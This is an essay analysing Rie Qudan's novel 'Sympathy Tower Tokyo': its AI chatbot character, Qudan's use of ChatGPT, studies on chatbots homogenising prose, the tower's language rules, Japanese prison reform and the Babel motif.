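The Spectator's reviewer reads the novel as a warning that AI may turn the world's languages into a "harmless but meaningless" soup. The two qualities don't have to go together. A sign saying that the second-floor toilet is for everyone offends few people and tells visitors exactly where to go. A string of insults may convey only that the speaker is angry. A phrase is empty when it rules nothing out, and Sara's buzzwords rule out little, because the tower's opponents could also claim to be for equality and coexistence.

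Nussbaum reasonably objects to equating inclusive language with meaningless language. If avoiding offence always makes words lose their meaning, then a disabled person who asks for a better term is asking others to say less. The book can be defended on the grounds that the equation is Sara and Takt's, and that Takt takes it from a pitch whose author didn't believe it. But no character seems to use inclusive words sincerely and precisely, so the reader never sees an alternative to their view.

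Walley asks why people made the AI so sensitive. Walley thinks the novel should be about how sensitive people themselves have become to violence in language, and that Qudan turns away from this subject early on. An obvious reason for the AI's sensitivity is commercial, since a company that sells a chatbot to everyone has good reason not to insult anyone. Careless words would also hurt some users, and a decent designer would care about that. Either way, the demand for careful language came before the chatbot. Most of the loanwords on Sara's list were in use well before ChatGPT, so AI-built can only have strengthened that demand.

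### How Qudan used ChatGPT

Qudan first tried ChatGPT out of curiosity, when it was new and she felt unsure of her future as a writer. She told Itakura that she asked it how to recover when she felt down, and that the reply was as good as a psychiatrist's advice column. As she kept using it, she noticed how these exchanges differed from talking to a person, and her discomfort gave her the idea of putting them in a novel.

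Qudan also asked the chatbot, in Japanese, what a prison might be called to suit today's values. Borkina, who takes the story from the NHK interview, reports that the suggestions ranged from "institution of positive rehabilitation" to "center of second chances", and that every one was a loanword in katakana. Qudan coined "sympathy tower" herself. The katakana struck her and led her to the theme of careless, superficial words that corrupt a society. One request is weak evidence about chatbots, particularly a request for something modern. A Japanese committee might well have come up with similar names, as the experts in Sara's imagination do.

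At the Akutagawa Prize press conference in January 2024, Qudan said that "probably about 5 percent of the whole text" came directly from generative AI. She later told Itakura that she had made up the figure on the spot. AI Business' *Author Admits to Using AI to Write Award-winning Novel* cites Kyodo for her clarification that she had used AI text only in AI-built's responses, that she had modified it to fit the flow, and that it "barely makes up a whole page". In a 143-page book, 5 per cent would be about seven pages and one page about 0.7 per cent.

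The Japan Times (2025) still repeated the first number, describing the bot's half of the dialogue as coming straight from ChatGPT and amounting to about 5 per cent. Walley's account, based on the NHK interview, is closer to the correction. It says Qudan used ChatGPT's responses to similar questions as a model for AI-built's voice and occasionally copied them word for word. The novelist Shūichi Yoshida, who was on the jury, says in the South China Morning Post's *Japan author sparks debate after revealing she used AI in book* that AI hardly came up and that the judges may have seen it as "just another character".

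ChatGPT's influence on the novel beyond those lines is harder to determine. Qudan told NHK that the novel "began with ChatGPT", but in the magazine *Bungei Shunjū*, apparently tired of the question, she insisted that the idea, the characters and all the prose outside the AI scenes were original. The statements are compatible if irritation with ChatGPT led her to an idea of her own.

### "Shadow Rain"

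Interviewers kept asking which 5 per cent of the novel AI had written, and Qudan never felt she had answered well. Then an editor at the advertising magazine *Kōkoku* proposed a story in which AI would write 95 per cent and she would write 5. She accepted so that people could compare the two. The result was "Shadow Rain" (*Kage no ame*, 2025). Puetzer's *From Writer to Database Operator?* describes its narrator as apparently an AI network that reflects on the extinction of humanity. The magazine published the story with the long exchange of prompts and replies.

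Qudan was not very impressed with the AI, and said it had no ideas "far beyond human intelligence". She told Domus that she had tried and failed to make it write a story "guided by its own desire, not mine". She said this was because its training makes it fulfil its users' desires, and that as long as it does so it "will remain just a tool".

Takt hears everybody's average wishes in the chatbot's prose, whereas Qudan found her own wishes coming back to her. A chatbot that worked as Takt describes would give everyone much the same bland answer, while one that worked as Qudan describes would tell Sara and Klein quite different things and flatter them both. Real chatbots can probably do either, depending on how much the user tells them.

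The percentages are also less informative than they look. Puetzer argues that a language model turns the author from a writer into a "database operator", who designs prompts, sets limits and steps in at chosen points. On that view, Qudan could have typed 5 per cent of "Shadow Rain" and still made most of the decisions that shaped it.

### Chatbot prose outside the novel

Qudan was reacting to the ChatGPT of 2023. *Stylometric comparisons of human versus AI-generated creative writing* (2025), by James O'Sullivan, compares stories that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote in March of that year with 250 that crowdworkers had written from the same prompts in 2019. The stories are about a person who creates an artificial human and falls in love with it. The human stories varied widely in how often they used the most common words, while each model's stories were much alike. This supports Takt's view, although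 250 people would naturally vary more than a few models. Newer models also resemble one another. For *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Liwei Jiang and colleagues asked 25 of them for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and most of the 1,250 answers described time as a river or a weaver.

Some evidence suggests that chatbots' wording enters human speech. Hiromu Yakura and colleagues, in *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication* (2025), analysed 360,445 academic talks on YouTube and 771,591 podcast episodes. Words that ChatGPT favours, such as "delve" and "meticulous", became abruptly more common after its release. Some speakers may have been reading scripts that a chatbot helped to write, though this is a likelier explanation for the talks than for the podcasts. Thorbecke cites a study of 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations from May 2024 to June 2025,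 in which more than 28 per cent of queries involved help with writing.

*AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2025), by Dhruv Agarwal, Mor Naaman and Aditya Vashistha, describes an experiment more relevant to Sara's fear of losing a language to foreign words. In it, 118 people from India and the United States wrote about subjects from their own cultures, with or without an AI's suggestions. The suggestions moved the Indian participants towards Western ways of writing. The participants wrote in English, so the experiment can't show whether a chatbot would push Japanese writers towards katakana.

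## Sympathy as a form of control

Unlike AI-built, Masaki Seto has a moral reason for preferring gentler words, because he thinks the word "criminal" hides how much offenders have suffered. Once the tower opens, he also tells its residents which words they may use.

### Seto's argument

Seto's case, as reviewers quote and summarise it, runs roughly as follows:

1. People who stay out of crime do so only because they had the good fortune, in a phrase that Complete Review quotes, "to be born into an environment capable of fostering goodness".
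2. People who commit crimes lacked that good fortune. In a passage from Seto's foreword that appears in Dolce Bellezza's *Sympathy Tower Tokyo by Rie Qudan* (2026), a blog review, he writes that the vast majority were victims first and got no help because they couldn't explain their circumstances.
3. The fortunate, *Homo felix*, should therefore acknowledge their privilege and regard offenders with "pity, tenderness, and compassion", words that Hoyt quotes from a summary of the treatise.
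4. The word "criminal" stands in the way of this, so *Homo miserabilis* should replace it.
5. Offenders went wrong for lack of happiness, so society should now provide it, in a beautiful building in central Tokyo.

Nobody chooses their upbringing, and many prisoners had a bad one. But an unhappy childhood can make a crime more likely without making it inevitable. Dolce Bellezza resents how often people excuse themselves from responsibility and goes to the other extreme, writing, "We are not victims unless we choose to be," but Sara did not choose to be a victim.

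Nussbaum finds the treatise almost deliberately glib, because Seto talks about "happiness" where others would talk about poverty and prejudice. She wonders whether Qudan is mocking the case for prison reform. Publishers Weekly, however, lists income inequality among the causes of crime in Seto's theory. If Seto took inequality seriously, he would presumably want to help poor families before anyone offended, which a tower for offenders cannot do. He also needs to explain why anyone should lock up victims. The usual answer is that some of them are dangerous, but the name *Homo miserabilis* does not allow for that.

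### Sympathy, empathy and pity

In July 2022 Tetsuya Yamagami shot former prime minister Shinzō Abe with a handmade gun. According to Vaid's (2026) report for Deutsche Welle, Yamagami said his mother's donations to the Unification Church had bankrupted the family, and he turned his anger on Abe, who had sent a video message to an event linked to the church. Some Japanese felt sorry for Yamagami. Qudan told Domus that the case left her wondering whether people should feel compassion for the attacker because of his tragic circumstances. She insisted that what the public felt "was sympathy, not empathy".

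In ordinary English, to sympathise is to feel sorry about someone's trouble, and to empathise is to understand or share the feeling from that person's point of view. Pity is close to sympathy but usually comes from someone better off and can include some contempt. So people could feel sorry for Yamagami's ruined family without trying to imagine how he came to build a gun. Qudan also remarked that three years later nobody talked about the case. The trial soon revived interest, and Vaid reports that more than 600 people queued for 31 public seats on the day of the sentence in January 2026. The judge sentenced Yamagami to life in prison, and his lawyers have appealed, according to NHK (2026).

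The Japanese words don't match the English ones exactly. *Dōjō* covers both sympathy and pity, while *kyōkan* (共感, "shared feeling") can translate either "sympathy" or "empathy" in the two dictionaries that Keio University's *「empathy」と「sympathy」と「共感」* compares. The tower's kanji name uses *dōjō*, so it refers to the feeling that is easier to have from a position of superiority. Meike, a reviewer on Goodreads, asks why nobody called it an empathy tower, and suggests that pitying people from a position of strength is much easier than seeing them as equals. The Imabari Nishi handout notes that *dōjō* is viewed with suspicion in Japanese human rights education. It cites the Suiheisha Declaration of 1922, in which members of Japan's former outcast communities demanded respect instead of pity.

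*Dōjō* can also be a better feeling than this. Ichirō Mori, in *同情について（下）*, uses the word to translate what the philosopher Hannah Arendt called compassion. Arendt found compassion in Dostoevsky's story of the Grand Inquisitor, where Jesus listens in silence to a churchman who has taken away people's freedom to make them happy. She contrasted it with the Inquisitor's eloquent pity. Seto, who publishes a book about the people he feels sorry for and then a special edition of it, seems closer to the Inquisitor.

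### Takt's mother and Sara

Takt's mother, the abandoned teenager in Seto's treatise, fits Seto's description of a victim well, but Takt is harder to classify. Walley calls her abusive, so Takt presumably had an unhappy childhood too, yet he enters the tower as an employee. Seto could reply that Takt must have been lucky in some other way, perhaps in his looks, but if staying out of crime is enough to prove that someone was lucky, no one's life could disprove the theory. Sympathy for the mother also makes it easy to overlook what she did to Takt.

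Sara is an even more awkward case, because she is officially fortunate although her boyfriend raped her and nobody believed her. The definition that Dolce Bellezza quotes makes everyone previously considered a non-criminal *Homo felix*. Her boyfriend is *Homo felix* too, because no court convicted him. If one had, he would have become *Homo miserabilis*, and Seto would have asked the public to feel for him. Either way, nobody has a duty to sympathise with Sara. Seto sees the harm in not being understood, and his victims who "couldn't explain their circumstances to others" sound much like Sara, but he reserves his care for people who go on to harm someone else.

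Sara has been lucky in other respects. The Imabari Nishi handout notes that she was gifted at mathematics and physics as a child and became rich without a major professional setback. For at least the first half of the novel, she doesn't consider that her success might be due to luck. Seto is right about that part of her life, but neither of his two labels fits someone who was lucky to have her talents but also had bad luck with her boyfriend.

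### Life in the tower

Admission to the tower involves a sympathy test. According to the publisher's description of the Chinese edition (2025), anyone whose wretched background forced them astray qualifies to live there. A test implies that some applicants fail, so somebody has to decide whose suffering counts, as Sara's listeners once did. People who cannot explain their circumstances may well do badly.

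Those who pass live comfortably. Nippon.com's review describes them wearing whatever they like, drinking coffee, reading and watching DVDs, with men and women living together as equals. A lift takes them to a library on the top floor, which Korea JoongAng Daily recommends for watching the summer fireworks.

The restrictions mostly concern language. The tower's rules, as Complete Review quotes them, forbid "all language of comparison" and ban social media as "the ultimate form of comparison". This makes some sense, since people often feel worse after comparing themselves with others online, but it also means a resident can't say that the food was better last year or that life outside might suit him more. Seto's distinction between the fortunate and the wretched is itself a comparison, so the residents could hardly explain why they live there.

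Seto reminds new arrivals of the two most important rules, which they have all agreed to in writing. The first is that residents may use words only to make themselves and others happy. The second is that "all words which do not make yourself and others happy must be forgotten." The rules forbid insults, but they also forbid complaining about a toothache. Under them, Sara could not tell anyone in the tower that a man had raped her. Takt moves his mother, who once lacked the words for what had happened to her, into the tower, and there she is supposed to forget any that she has learned since.

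The residents are mostly silent when Takt observes them. Nussbaum explains that they have forgotten the words for anything negative and so cannot express it. But they may be silent out of caution, since people don't normally forget words because a rule tells them to, and saying nothing is the safest way to obey. The publisher's description includes a question about life in the tower and the answer that it is happy beyond words, which sounds like a joke about the rules.

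The tower is still a prison in the ordinary sense, because residents may not go out during their sentences. Nussbaum says that many decline to leave afterwards, and Walley says that nobody has left by the end of the story. No guard forces them to stay, but they are comfortable, and without comparisons or unhappy words they have trouble finding a reason to go. They consented, but they signed the form while they could still object, and they may no longer know how to change their minds. Seto controls them by limiting what they can want. Still, someone who was homeless or beaten before prison might have good reasons to stay, and a critic who calls this brainwashing should be able to name a better life that is open to them.

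Both Nippon.com's review and the Imabari Nishi handout compare the novel with George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* (1949). In Orwell's novel, the ruling Party keeps removing words from its language, Newspeak, until nobody can think a disloyal thought. Seto's second rule also assumes that removing words prevents thoughts. But the Party also spies on people and tortures them, and it wants power for its own sake, whereas Seto apparently wants the residents to be happy. His rule is stricter in one respect, because speakers of Newspeak can still call something "ungood".

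Sympathy also puts pressure on the public. Takt reflects that good people are now simply compassionate people, and ArtReview's critic concludes that the tower exists for those around it, to declare that they have done their duty. Anyone who opposes it then looks like a bad person. The European Review of Books notes that "prison" has become a prohibited word. Yet the pressure is far from complete. Kirkus Reviews (2025) quotes protesters' signs, including "Sympathy for the Victims, not the Criminals!"

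### Too much tolerance, or too little

Some critics read the novel as a satire of excessive tolerance. The New York Times review finds a subtle irony in how AI and progressivism both promise to benefit humanity and then harm the human spirit. Dolce Bellezza was relieved that Qudan did not condone Seto's opinions.

The Imabari Nishi teacher's handout says that a similar interpretation in Amazon reviews misses the point. It describes the tower as a respectable-looking device for segregating people and argues that segregation is not real inclusion. It compares the tower with the apartment towers of Tokyo's rich, then asks whether the rich are so different from the residents if they too never leave their own world and hear only one side of things. Nussbaum also thinks that sympathy in the novel separates people more permanently while nobody examines why they differ. She quotes Takt: "Creating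 a utopia always means cutting off all contact with the outside world." He adds that the same is true of dystopias.

The tower's rules fit this second interpretation better, because a society that tolerated too much would presumably not restrict gloomy conversation. But Qudan could be both mocking progressives and criticising segregation, if her target is people who speak kindly of offenders and then shut them away.

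Erin believes that Qudan refuses to choose, and calls the book "more an invitation for discussion than a polemic", but Emma, another Goodreads reviewer, complains that it leaves the reader nothing to decide. The handout quotes Qudan's remark in *Bungei Shunjū* that she had not consciously set out to write a critical novel. The teacher still finds it full of criticism, though without solutions. That seems fair, since an author can show what is wrong with Seto's rules without knowing how a prison should be run.

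### Prison reform in Japan

When World Literature Today asked Qudan about real movement towards a more sympathetic penal system, she cited a newspaper article from February 2024, after the novel was published. It reported that the Justice Ministry would have everyone held in prisons and detention centres addressed by surname with *-san*, the ordinary polite title. Qudan considers a luxurious prison tower entirely possible, but the real change is much smaller than Seto's. Japanese speakers use *-san* for neighbours and colleagues, and a guard who uses it is being polite without taking any view of a prisoner's guilt or childhood.

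A revision of the Penal Code that took effect on 1 June 2025 merged imprisonment with compulsory labour (*chōeki*) and imprisonment without it (*kinko*) into a single sentence, *kōkinkei* (拘禁刑). Under Article 12, prisons may give inmates the work or guidance they need to reform. Japan's lawmakers thus moved towards rehabilitation without adopting a loanword. The name they chose is written in kanji and means roughly "confinement punishment", so it still identifies prison as a punishment.

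### Klein's complaint

Max Klein attacks the tower more bluntly than anyone else. In the passage that Dolce Bellezza quotes, he compares the residents to celebrities lounging in a luxury high-rise, except that celebrities, he says, can go out but pay an astronomical rent, while taxpayers support the residents. Then he swears and shouts that he wants to live there too. Dolce Bellezza takes this as Qudan showing that free housing for offenders would be unproductive, but Klein mostly sounds envious. He has a point about fairness to people who work for a living, but in this passage he ignores what the rules do to the residents, who could not have written his article without breaking them.

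Klein also asks his hosts whether they built up their whole language in order to lie, a line quoted in the Imabari Nishi handout. The question is reasonable when applied to a prison that calls its guards "supporters", though it is absurd as a theory of Japanese.

Even with his article, the novel has little about crime. Walley learned surprisingly little about why the tower's backers wanted such an expensive revolution in justice. Nussbaum finds hardly any criminals among the characters and no victims except Sara. Qudan might answer that residents who have forgotten their unhappy words cannot tell their stories. That could excuse the residents' silence in 2030, but their victims live outside the tower and could still speak.

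### The ending

Neither Seto nor Sara triumphs in the end. Complete Review does not reveal Seto's fate, but hints that he, "so sure of himself and his beautiful idea", learns how hard it is to stay certain. Sara abandons architecture. The Imabari Nishi handout quotes her as saying in 2030 that all her mistakes came from using words to deceive her own heart. She had once relied on words to hold herself together. Dolce Bellezza quotes a passage in which she rejects "maybe" and "could" as weak materials, like sand not yet mixed with cement, that would make her foundations unstable.

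In the final scene, as the handout describes it, Sara stands before the tower and stiffens until she is like a small tower herself. She tries to stay upright by her own will, but a man sets her in concrete, and people say "Ecce homo". In the Gospel of John, Pontius Pilate says these words, "behold the man", as he shows the beaten Jesus to the crowd. The handout explains that Pilate was pointing out how much Jesus had already suffered, and that the crowd would not forgive him, so the phrase failed as an appeal for sympathy. The handout also suggests that Sara was a prisoner too, and recalls Takt's remark that she could have left her prison. The Latin fits a novel about *Homo felix* and *Homo miserabilis*, because Sara is at last just *homo*, with no adjective.

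### Babel reversed

In Genesis, people who share one language build a tower towards heaven, and God confuses their speech so that they no longer understand one another. Sara predicts "Babel all over again" in the novel's first lines, but she blames people who "had begun to abuse language", each in their own way. Walley therefore sees the tower as the result of people misusing words until everyone is talking only to themselves, whereas in Genesis the tower leads to the confusion. But Sara also expects the tower to throw the language into disarray, so perhaps she thinks it will make an existing confusion worse.

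Nussbaum finds a different reversal of the Babel story, in which people separate because their language is standardised rather than because their languages multiply. This reading fits the residents, who share a small stock of happy words and can't discuss much else with anyone outside. Walley's version better describes Sara, who delivers many of her thoughts to a sleeping man. Walley adds that readers see too little of life after the opening to know whether the tower fixes anything.
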